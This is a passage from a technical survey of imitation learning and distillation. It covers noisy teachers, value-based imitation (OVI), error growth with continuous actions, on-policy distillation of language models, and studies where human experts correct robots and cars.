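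In the first task, the student added 31 numbers modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and wrote down every running total. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total, it wrote only random digits. Only about 1 in 340 of its recordings was correct throughout. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. The clone and two forms of standard distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million problems. With a clean teacher, the clone learned fastest.

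Standard distillation is interactive too, so its failure shows that asking the expert isn't enough. A student that samples its tokens makes mistakes, and in this task the teacher answers at random after any wrong total, including the student's. The greedy student gets the early totals right first, so the teacher's later answers stay useful. Only larger amounts of randomness did serious harm. The noise in this task is deliberately severe, and Sriraman and colleagues describe it as a worst case. With shorter sums and milder noise, a few slips sometimes even helped the clone, as they would on the soft-verged road.

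The second task was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was one with 270 million. At ordinary randomness (temperature 1), the teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems. At temperature 4, it solved none and often produced strings of random characters. With the teacher at temperature 4, the clone fell below the student's starting accuracy of 9.09%, and standard distillation ended at 0%. The paper's results for NAIL are inconsistent. According to the main text, only the version in which the teacher scores the student's tokens passed the starting accuracy, but according to the appendix, both versions did. Either way, a teacher that solved no problems still gave some useful feedback on single tokens.

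A person could not replace these teachers, because the addition task alone used up to 3 million problems with 31 answers each, and scoring a token requires its exact probability. On GSM8K, all the interactive methods also clearly beat the clone when the teacher ran at ordinary randomness. The noise theory doesn't explain this very well. A likelier reason is that the student was too small to copy the teacher exactly.

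### Representing values instead of actions

If the learner is too small, the expert's policy isn't among its candidates, and the guarantees for cloning no longer apply. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, show that an interactive learner may not need to represent that policy. It is enough to represent the expert's *value function*:

Q(s, a) = expected total reward after taking action a in state s, if the expert acts from then on

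Suppose the toy road has a pothole in its centre, and the expert passes it on the left or right depending on the picture on a nearby billboard. A clone has to learn which side goes with each picture, while the value function only has to represent that both sides are equally good and the pothole is bad.

The difference can be very large. Viano and colleagues construct tasks in which the expert's choice depends on n bits of irrelevant detail. Singling out one policy from any set that covers all the possible experts takes about 2ⁿ bits, or roughly 1,000 for n = 10. A set of value functions with two adjustable numbers covers the same experts. Viano and colleagues concede that always choosing the same action would be optimal in these tasks, so the example shows only how hard exact copying can be.

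Values are useful because of a standard identity for the learner's loss:

suboptimality = Σₕ average over the learner's states at step h of [ Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action) ]

The learner doesn't know Q, but it has a set of candidates that includes Q. If no candidate assigns the expert's actions a much higher average value than the learner's, the loss must be small. Checking this requires interaction, because the average is over the learner's own states.

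### OVI, one step at a time

The algorithm OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning) builds a separate rule for each step of the run, starting with step 1. For step h it does the following:

1. Run the finished rules for steps 1 to h − 1 many times, and note the state reached each time.
2. Ask the expert for one action in each of these states.
3. Start with a rule that chooses all actions equally often.
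4. Find the candidate value function under which the expert's answers beat the current rule by the most.
5. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(step size × its value under that function), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 K times without asking the expert again. Average the K rules, freeze the result and move on to step h + 1.

OVI's game between a policy and an opponent that looks for the policy's weakest point resembles the maxmin method, but OVI needs no planner or knowledge of how actions change the state. Working step by step keeps the game manageable because the states at step h depend only on rules that are already fixed, so they don't shift while the learner adjusts its rule for that step.

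For a loss of at most ε, with A actions and a set 𝒬 of candidate value functions, the number of expert answers is at most of order

H⁵ · R⁴ · log A · log(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴

apart from further logarithmic factors. The expert's policy can be as complicated as it likes, since only the number of value functions appears. The other terms are discouraging, though. For a run of just ten steps with R = 1, three actions, 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 11 billion answers. A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's answers and lowers the order to H³ · R² · log(|𝒬|/δ) / ε², or about a million in this example. At five seconds each, that is still nearly 1,400 hours for a person.

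### Why recordings are not enough for values

Suppose a car reaches a fork where the left and right roads are equally good for the expert, who always goes left. On the right road, the car must later choose between two lanes, only one of which leads to the destination. Two candidate value functions are identical at the fork and on the left road but differ on which lane is correct. Recordings of the expert never show the right road, so both candidates fit them equally well.

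A learner that chooses actions only by their value has no reason to prefer left. It goes right half the time and picks the wrong lane on half of those trips, so it loses a quarter of the reward on average. Viano and colleagues prove a loss of at least this size in a task with only three states, however many recordings the learner has.

An offline learner could memorise "left" for one fork, but if there are X such forks and the expert picks a side arbitrarily at each, it has to memorise every choice. By the general theorem, every offline method can need on the order of X/ε recordings, even with two candidate value functions and runs of two steps. For 10,000 forks and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 recordings. An interactive learner needs only one answer from the expert on the right road. Recordings would also be enough if the expert sometimes took that road. Viano and colleagues prove a guarantee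 for optimal experts whose recordings cover the relevant states well.

The theorem assumes that the candidates include the expert's true value function, although OVI never observes a reward. The designer must therefore know enough about the task to choose a suitable set. Knowing the reward function doesn't replace this knowledge. In another two-step example, the learner knows the reward exactly and can query the expert, but it still needs on the order of X/ε runs because it can't learn from the reward which action leads where.

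### Shrinking the learner

The main experiment used four simulated control tasks. In each task, the expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had two layers of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units. Offline methods received ten expert trajectories, while interactive methods had ten rounds in which the expert labelled the learner's own runs. Viano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds.

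With 64 units, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the network shrank, while OVI performed best across the range and still did well with 2 units. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns values, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. Combining values with interaction therefore seems to matter more than either alone. A person could also label ten short runs, although the experts here were programs.

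The version of OVI in these tests used one rule for all steps instead of building a rule for each, so the experiment supports the general idea more than the theorem. In a separate simulation, OVI soon earned as much reward as the expert, but its runs stayed as different from the expert's as they had been at the start, while DAgger's gradually became more similar. This is fine if only reward matters, but less so if people expect the learner to behave like the expert.

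### Errors that grow when actions are continuous

The modern proof for cloning relies on the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in a run. This works when there are only three steering actions. If the action is an angle, the clone will almost never match it exactly, so that chance is essentially 1 and the resulting limit is uninformative. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the problem isn't limited to the proof, because tiny errors can grow exponentially even in systems that seem to tolerate errors very well.

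They consider systems where the effect of any nudge decays exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. The learner has only recordings of the expert and doesn't know how the system responds to its controls.

A simplified version of their construction has two coordinates, and the learner knows that one of two systems is the real one. If nobody steers, they change as follows at each step:

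- System 1: new x = 1.2x + 0.3y, new y = −0.3x + 0.6y
- System 2: new x = −0.95x + 0.3y, new y = 0.6y

Both systems settle to zero on their own, but system 1 settles only because y pulls x back. In the recordings, x is always 0, and the expert adds −0.3y to the first coordinate, which keeps x at 0. A learner that copies this action removes the pull that made system 1 stable.

Suppose a small error pushes x away from 0, where no recording shows what the expert would do. If the learner adds a·x to the first coordinate, the error is multiplied at every step by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by −0.95 + a in system 2. Stability requires a below −0.2 in system 1 and above −0.05 in system 2, so no single value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, still lets the error grow by 7.5% per step in either system, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 96 steps.

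The full theorem covers every offline method whose final policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds at most the same random noise everywhere. If ε is the error that n recordings allow on the expert's own states, the error when the learner acts is, in the worst case, at least a constant times

min( 1.05^H · ε,  1/(M·L²) )

L limits how steeply the policy can change, and M limits how sharply it can bend. In the theorem, ε shrinks as n^(−s/k), where k is the number of dimensions over which the learner must estimate the expert's behaviour and s measures how smooth that behaviour is. At 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,000, so if s = k, compensating for that growth would take about 17,000 times as many recordings.

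This result shows how offline learning can fail, but does not by itself show that interaction would fix the problem. In the two-system example, one expert answer at a state with x away from 0 would reveal which response is right. But Simchowitz and colleagues do not analyse an interactive learner, so they give no query count to compare with the number a person could answer. The missing fact is also about the system rather than the expert's intentions, so an engineer could supply it with a model of the dynamics. A learner that knows the dynamics can restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

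### Richer policies and broader recordings

A learner with more complicated policies can avoid this particular problem. In the example, it could use a = −1.2 at odd steps and a = 0.95 at even steps. In either system, one of these values cancels the error completely, so x returns to 0 within two steps. A learner with a memory could instead work out which system it is in from how x responds. A learner could also choose between the two values at random at each step, though the error would occasionally become very large before it disappeared.

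Simulations of a similar system are consistent with this. The ordinary clone's errors while acting increased during training, even as its error on held-out expert data fell. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and improved further when it carried out four or eight actions in a row before observing the state again. But random controls produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because this system is stable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues treat the benefits of richer policies as preliminary evidence. They also prove that if the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, no offline method avoids exponential error growth, whatever kind of policy it uses.

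Plain cloning has a firmer guarantee when the expert data is broader. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in all directions and the expert keeps the system stable, cloning with smooth policies is enough once its error on those states is small. The error when acting is then at most that error times a factor proportional to H, plus a term for states near the edge of the data. Random disturbances during the demonstrations can produce this spread in systems that the controls can move in every direction. A person could provide such data without answering queries, for example by demonstrating while a motor nudges the robot off course. The recordings must contain the person's corrections but not the nudges, or the learner will copy both.

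## Experiments with language models: fixed teacher answers or a teacher scoring every attempt

A language model is a policy, like the driver on the toy road. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A complete answer is a trajectory, and the horizon is the answer's length, which can exceed 10,000 tokens on a hard maths problem. In distillation, the expert is a teacher model and the learner is a student model.

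Fine-tuning a student on stored teacher answers is behaviour cloning with the log loss, so it needs only offline access to the teacher. On-policy distillation is interactive because the teacher scores every token of the student's own answers during training. Since the teacher is a program, this takes computation and access to the teacher's probabilities, but no human attention.

### Two measures of disagreement

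Both methods push the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

forward KL = Σᵥ π_T(v) · log( π_T(v) / π_S(v) )

reverse KL = Σᵥ π_S(v) · log( π_S(v) / π_T(v) )

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and π_T(v) and π_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. Both measures are 0 when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher has a 49.5% chance of factorising, a 49.5% chance of expanding and a 1% chance of making a slip. Two students compare with this teacher as follows.

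| Student | Factorise | Expand | Slip | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| B | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Student B has the lower forward KL because it uses both of the teacher's methods, even though it makes mistakes a third of the time. Student A has almost dropped one of those methods, but it has the lower reverse KL because it rarely does anything the teacher would avoid.

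Stored answers are samples from the teacher, so fine-tuning on them minimises the forward KL. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL, because the student generates the tokens. This pairing is only a convention, since the student can also train on the forward KL with text it wrote itself if the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary are available.

### The training loop

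Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes the most common version of the loop:

1. The student writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The teacher computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. It writes nothing itself, so one pass over the answer is enough.
3. Each token receives the score log π_T − log π_S.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
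5. The updated student writes the next batch.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If the teacher gave it 90%, the score is about +0.6. The average score equals minus the reverse KL, so raising the average brings the student closer to the teacher. A token's score doesn't depend on the tokens after it, so the teacher can score unfinished answers too.

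One of the company's examples is a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gives the most negative scores to tokens that begin a wrong line of reasoning. It gives the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

Thinking Machines Lab credits DAgger as an inspiration, but DAgger's expert supplies the right action, whereas a score only rates the action the student took. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that when a negative score lowers one token's probability, the update raises the others in proportion to the probability they already have. A good token that the student almost never writes therefore becomes only slightly more likely. Fine-tuning on stored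 answers first can introduce such tokens, and the company starts that way.

### The case for scoring every attempt

The best-known figures come from the Qwen3 Technical Report, which describes a family of open-weight models. A student fine-tuned on teacher answers solved 55.0% of AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation from the same kind of starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, presumably not counting the teacher's training. Neither result shows what further fine-tuning on stored answers would have achieved.

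Thinking Machines Lab did include that comparison in its replication. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought the model to 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The company did not continue fine-tuning to 70%, but it extrapolated from its fine-tuning results that this would take about two million prompts. The table gives its estimates of the computation, in floating-point operations.

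| Training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts (to 60%) | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning on 2 million prompts (to about 70%, extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation (from 60% to 70%) | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation takes 1.66 × 10²⁰ operations. If the teacher's answers already exist, fine-tuning takes 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, all for training the student, which is 9 times as many. If the teacher still has to write the answers, fine-tuning takes 4.9 × 10²¹, or about 30 times as many. The company's claim of a 9- to 30-fold saving comes from these two ratios.

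The compute listed for two million prompts is four times the figure for 400,000, so it appears to count only the additional 1.6 million. If so, the saving applies only to the second stage of training. Including the shared first stage, training on fixed answers takes about 3.4 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the answers already exist, and about 4.4 times as much if they don't. That is still a large saving, but much of the training in the on-policy run also relied on stored answers.

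The two methods also used different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the stored answers, while Qwen3-8B scored the student's attempts (the table assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, which overstates the compute needed for scoring). A different set of stored answers might have produced a better result. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a student of the same size that also learned from stored answers, scored 86%, although the number of prompts used to train it is unknown.

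The advantage over reinforcement learning is easier to explain, because reinforcement learning scores a whole answer once, while the teacher scores every token. In a cleaner test, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. This saving applies only to copying a good policy, since the teacher first had to be trained with reinforcement learning.

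When the teacher scores every attempt, computation can also make up for a shortage of prompts, because the student can keep producing new answers to the same prompt. With a single maths problem, the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME'24 after 20 training steps and 5,120 scored answers.

### Changing one thing at a time

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated three choices that most comparisons change together: which model writes the text, which KL direction the loss uses, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the student. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then distilled each teacher into a 1-billion-parameter student for 150 steps, using three random seeds per setting.

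The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. The KL direction mattered much more. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with the forward KL, regardless of which model wrote the text or which of the two learning rates was used, but ranged from 35% to 72% with the reverse KL.

The corrections that the two losses make explain much of this difference. The gradient for a token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, is

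forward:  π_S(v) − π_T(v)

reverse:  π_S(v) · [ log( π_S(v) / π_T(v) ) − reverse KL ]

Suppose the teacher gives a token 50% and the student gives it 0.1%. The forward gradient is −0.499. If the reverse KL is 1, the reverse gradient is only about −0.007, because it is multiplied by the student's probability. The forward gradient never exceeds 1 in size, but the reverse gradient can become very large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none. Training on the reverse KL is therefore less stable and depends more on the text containing what the student would write.

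Piskorz and colleagues checked this by blending the two models' probabilities to generate text that ranged from the student's style to the teacher's. On Countdown with three numbers, accuracy with the forward KL stayed above 80% across the whole range. With the reverse KL and the lower learning rate, accuracy rose as the text became more like the student's own.

They also tested whether on-policy training protects a model's earlier abilities. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, with only modest differences between training on student-written and teacher-written text. Thinking Machines Lab had reported that on-policy distillation could restore lost abilities. After it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, the model's instruction-following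 score fell from 85% to 79%, and distillation from the original model raised it to 83%. Both results can hold, because restoring lost abilities with the original model as teacher is a different task from preventing the loss.

On-policy text did help when the test was harder than the training. Students trained on three-number Countdown attempted four-number puzzles without further training, and those that had learned from their own text scored 10 to 15% higher, with either KL direction. This advantage did not reliably last through 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles. The best final results came from students that had learned from teacher-written text, even though they started near 0%.

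### Why both sets of results can be right

The Qwen3 figures compare on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, and the replication compares it with a projected amount of fine-tuning. Both measure how much computation it takes to reach a given score. Piskorz and colleagues instead gave each method the same number of updates and measured the student's accuracy. A method may reach a given score with less computation even if its highest achievable score is no better. Matching the number of updates also leaves out the extra computation that on-policy training needs, because the student has to keep writing new text while stored answers can be reused.

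The length of the answers probably matters too. The teachers' answers in the three main tasks averaged 94 to 135 tokens, which gives a student little room to drift into unfamiliar text. In another test, on maths problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, on-policy text with the reverse KL did best. That test had only one run per setting, and the best accuracies ranged from 53.3% to 59.0%, so it is weak evidence at most.

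The two methods' nearly equal results on the short tasks also fit the theory of Foster and colleagues, in which cloning with the log loss needs no more runs than DAgger when the student can represent the expert. A small student can probably imitate its teacher closely on a narrow task, so it mostly sees text like its training data in testing. On the four-number puzzle it makes more mistakes and reaches situations that the teacher's answers never covered, much like the driving clone at position 2. Interaction could have a further advantage when the teacher is noisy, which is the case NAIL addresses.

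### When the teacher's scores do not help

A stronger teacher can fail to improve the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-1.5B with each of two teachers that had similar maths scores. Training with JustRL-1.5B, which is the student model after reinforcement learning, closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. Training with R1-Distill-7B, the slightly stronger teacher, produced no improvement.

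One condition for success is that the teacher has capabilities the student's earlier training did not already offer. R1-Distill-7B came from the same training pipeline as the student and was mainly a larger version of it. Versions of such teachers that had gone through further reinforcement learning improved their students far more. In a reverse experiment, JustRL-1.5B was the student and its own earlier version was the teacher. Training erased everything that reinforcement learning had added. Using R1-Distill-7B as the teacher instead caused almost exactly the same decline, even though it scored slightly higher than the student.

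The other condition is that the two models reason in similar ways. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the tokens to which each model assigns the highest probability at the same point in the text. In successful training the overlap rose from about 72% to over 91%, while in the failed run it stagnated. A base model learned more from a teacher with higher initial overlap than from one with comparable maths scores but a different style. The difference persisted after the overlaps had converged.

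The failed teacher's scores still distinguished good answers from bad ones. A randomly chosen correct answer received a higher average score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the teacher that succeeded. The team suspects that the failed teacher's corrections point in conflicting directions and partly cancel, but has not tested this.

Long answers cause another problem. The team took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, its advantage was only 0.02. DAgger's guarantee is useful when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, and after 16,000 tokens the teacher mostly couldn't. Training worked best with answers limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became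 unstable in its later stages with limits of 10,000 and 15,000.

Training on stored answers can prepare a student to learn from a teacher's scores. In one of the failing pairs, researchers fine-tuned the student on 200,000 teacher answers before starting on-policy distillation. This student began distillation with a higher overlap than one that went straight to it, and stayed ahead throughout. It also received much more training, so the experiment doesn't show how best to divide a fixed budget. The approach resembles Warm-Stagger, in which recordings bring the learner to states where querying the expert becomes useful.

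### Scoring only some of the answers

Since the teacher's scores are not equally useful everywhere, several teams have tried asking for fewer of them. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, choose the answers before the teacher sees any. Their method, SR-OPD, works as follows:

1. The student writes four answers to a maths problem, and a program checks the results.
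2. If all four are right or all are wrong, the teacher scores nothing.
3. Otherwise, the method compares the student's internal activations during each wrong answer with those during a right one. It looks for wrong answers that drift away and do not return, and gives preference to short ones.
4. The teacher scores only the wrong answer that ranks highest.

The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for three pairs of models.

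| Teacher and student family | Every answer scored | SR-OPD | Share of teacher input used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 37.48% | 37.55% | 3.64% |
| Skywork and DeepSeek | 41.88% | 41.79% | 3.46% |
| Granite | 15.18% | 15.11% | 5.02% |

None of the three differences in accuracy is statistically distinguishable from zero. The selection rule may account for less of this than the method's design suggests. In separate tests with a 5% budget, the full rule gained only about one percentage point over scoring randomly chosen wrong answers. The method also reduces only the text the teacher has to process. The student still writes four answers to every problem, and the method works only where a program can check them.

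Scoring fewer answers can have little effect on total training time. In *BAS-OPD* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the teacher and student are versions of the same vision-language model. The student sees a whole image, while the teacher sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part. The teacher scores only the quarter of answers for which a small predictor forecasts a large and confident correction. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 81.60%, against 79.76% when the teacher scored every answer and 79.25% when it scored a random quarter. The selected answers were short, so the teacher scored only 15.78% as many tokens as when it scored every answer.

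Total training time fell by only 9.84% because scoring had taken about 47 of the 500 seconds in each step. These results come from a single seed, so the gain in accuracy over full scoring is less certain than the reduction in queries.

A human expert would score tokens far more slowly than the teacher program. With full scoring, the teacher rated about 2.17 million tokens in 86 minutes of computation. A person who needed five seconds per token would take about 3,000 hours, or 475 hours for the reduced set.

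### Writing one step from each state

Many commercial models return text but not the probabilities behind it. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the teacher write text instead of scoring the student's. The method splits the student's completed answer into steps, such as paragraphs of a proof or single actions in a game. From the beginning of each step, the teacher writes what it would have done next, and the student trains on these passages with the log loss. The student's own answer stays unchanged, so the teacher always continues from a state that the student reached itself.

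If the whole answer counts as one step, this method is ordinary fine-tuning on teacher answers. If each token is a step, it approximates on-policy distillation with the forward KL. Steps of intermediate length let the teacher show a correction that takes several tokens.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, success rose from 65.72% with token scoring to 84.29% in familiar settings, and from 60.45% to 82.09% in unfamiliar ones. Success on the hardest tasks stayed at 10.74%. The token-scoring figures come from an earlier paper by another team. In the paper's own tests on four maths benchmarks, the average rose from 47.7% to 57.7%.

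The maths student also beat its teacher, which averaged 46.0%, so copying alone doesn't explain the result. Its solutions contained more steps as training went on, which may be part of the reason. The two methods also used different learning rates, and the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues show how much that can matter.

This method reduces the need for access to the teacher more than it reduces computation. For each student answer, the teacher writes passages that add up to about one full answer, roughly as much as ordinary fine-tuning requires. The teacher can write all the passages in parallel, and in a game it doesn't have to wait for the environment to respond.

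### Storing the scores in advance

Song and Zheng point out that who writes the text is separate from when the teacher is consulted. In Lightning OPD, a student that has already learned from teacher answers writes a fixed set of its own answers, the teacher scores them once, and training uses the stored scores. Access to the teacher is offline even though the student writes the text, because the teacher plays no part once training starts.

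Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, compared this with live scoring on maths and on questions that require several web-style searches. The table shows their results for a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 32 billion. The search questions are scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between the student's answer and the correct one. The GPU hours leave out the one-time work of building the store.

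| Method | Maths accuracy | GPU hours | Search F1 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting point | 52.0% | – | 45.2 | – |
| Live scoring | 58.4% | 94.0 | 48.4 | 146.0 |
| Stored scores (Lightning OPD) | 59.2% | 8.0 | 42.1 | 13.6 |
| Stored partial distributions (DistOPD) | 60.2% | 8.2 | 49.5 | 13.8 |

Stored scores were enough for maths but made the search student worse than it had been at the start, probably because a single number contains so little information. Suppose the student gave a recorded token a probability of 80% and the teacher gave it 40%. From the stored score, the student can learn to lower this probability but not where the other 40 percentage points should go, and it may spread them over nonsense. With live scoring, the nonsense would eventually turn up in a new answer and receive a negative score, but a fixed store never includes new answers.

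The measurements fit this explanation, since the search student's probabilities became much flatter during training. The student's and teacher's probabilities also differed more on search initially. The teacher gave 27% of the student's tokens a considerably lower probability than the student did, compared with 13% in maths.

The team's method, DistOPD, stores the teacher's probabilities for several likely tokens at selected positions, plus a single figure for all other tokens. The store is up to 4.2 times larger but stays below 8 gigabytes. DistOPD performed about as well as live scoring on both tasks, using roughly a tenth of the GPU hours. All of these experiments used one student size. Each maths benchmark has only 30 problems, so differences of one or two points on those benchmarks mean little.

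### Teaching a web agent on a budget

When the teacher is a commercial model, every call costs money, and some calls produce nothing useful. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) study a small web agent that learns from GPT-4o while working through a series of tasks. When the agent fails a task, the teacher demonstrates it, much as in the protocol that Amin and colleagues proved theorems about. In this study, however, a program decides whether the agent has failed, and the teacher may fail as well.

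Before each call to the teacher, GPT-4o, the system looks up similar earlier failures, estimates how likely GPT-4o is to succeed, and skips the call if the chance is too low. It keeps only the three or four actions from a successful demonstration to which the student assigns the lowest probability, and the three or four mistakes from the failed attempt that the student is most likely to repeat. Training then makes the teacher's actions more probable relative to the student's mistakes. DPO and SimPO are two common methods for this kind of training. The table compares this approach with calling the teacher after every failure and training on complete demonstrations.

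| Benchmark and method | Successes, every failure taught | Successes, budgeted | Teacher calls, every failure taught | Teacher calls, budgeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB (125 tasks), DPO | 37.5 | 40.5 | 87 | 65 |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 44.5 | 40.5 | 76.5 | 63.5 |
| TimeWarp (150 tasks), DPO | 41 | 39 | 105 | 76.5 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 50 | 46 | 97.5 | 77 |

Without any teaching, the agent completed 30 tasks on MiniWoB and 14 on TimeWarp. Budgeting reduced teacher calls by 22.6% on average and the student's training computation by 52.1%, but it also lowered the number of successes in three of the four settings. These losses were small compared with the gain from teaching on TimeWarp, but on MiniWoB with SimPO they were more than a quarter of the gain.

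Skipping the less promising calls only partly solved the problem of an unreliable teacher. In one set of MiniWoB runs, when the system called GPT-4o after every failure, 41 of 87 calls produced no usable demonstration. With the full method, 28 of 66 calls still produced none.

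## Studies with human experts: time, attention and the quality of corrections

A teacher program gives equally good answers whether or not it is in control, and it can score millions of tokens without tiring. How well people correct a robot, by contrast, depends on how the method collects their corrections, and they may spend far more time watching the robot than correcting it.

### Labelling a robot's mistakes on video

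In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. An attempt succeeded if the centre of at least one object ended up 10 cm or more from the centres of the others. The arm could rotate and extend, and a neural network chose its movements from an overhead camera image.

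Each student first drove the arm through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. The student then trained one policy by adding 40 more demonstrations and another by labelling 40 of the robot's own runs, as in DAgger. In those runs the robot acted alone, and the student watched a half-speed video of each run and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved in each state. The robot retrained after every 20 labelled runs. The order of the two tasks varied between students, and a session took about two hours.

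Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in about 60% of tests, compared with about 40% for policies trained partly on labels. In the racing game that Ross and colleagues used, policies trained partly on labels did better.

The labels were part of the problem. Laskey's team asked five of the students to drive the arm through five demonstrations each and then reproduce their own movements with the mouse. Perfect agreement would have given a correlation of 1, but the correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension.

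People steer by feeling how the car responds, but someone labelling a video has to predict the effect of a movement that never takes place. On the toy road, the driver of a drifting car turns the wheel slightly and straightens up as the car comes round. A person labelling a video sees the car keep drifting whatever label they give, and may well ask for a sharper turn in every frame. Shared control causes a similar problem. Kelly and colleagues compare it to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's overcorrections make an aircraft swing back and forth. Pilots who notice that they have lost some authority over the controls tend to react more strongly, and so end up working against the control system.

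The states were also harder, because a half-trained policy pushed the arm into places the students never visited when driving, and from which it had to back out or turn sharply. On held-out runs, the policies trained partly on labels missed the right extension by an average of 3.4 mm, compared with 2.1 mm for the others. Inconsistent labels could explain some of this difference too.

In tests with a perfect simulated expert on 100 random grid worlds, labels on the robot's own states clearly helped a simple linear learner but gave no advantage to one that used deep decision trees. This agrees with later proofs by Foster and colleagues that cloning does as well as DAgger if the learner can represent the expert.

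Laskey's team also prove that labelling can permanently mislead a very simple learner. Suppose a run passes three junctions, and the learner can only turn left at all of them or right at all of them. The expert turns left at the first junction. Three times in four this leads to a good branch, where the expert turns left twice more. Otherwise it leads to a bad branch, where the expert turns right twice. If the only initial recording comes from the bad branch, most of its labels are "right", so the learner turns right. It then reaches the bad branch on every run, and each run adds two more "right" labels and one "left". The chance of this bad start is 1 in 4 with one initial recording and 1 in 256 with four. A learner that kept collecting expert recordings would eventually have five "left" labels for every "right" and choose left.

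The student experiment was a pilot with one task and one labelling interface. It is good evidence against asking people to label video frames, but it provides little evidence about corrections people make while driving.

### Taking the wheel

In HG-DAgger, the expert takes over when they judge that the car is no longer safe. In Kelly and colleagues' real-car tests, the expert took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button.

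The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster than DAgger or further cloning did. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner drove more of the time. Kelly's team suspect that the apparent lag in the controls had begun to degrade the labels. In HG-DAgger's last round, the expert supplied fewer labels than planned because they rarely needed to take over.

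In the tests on the real car, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one simulated obstacle. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one simulated obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly's team had too little driving data to draw statistical conclusions.

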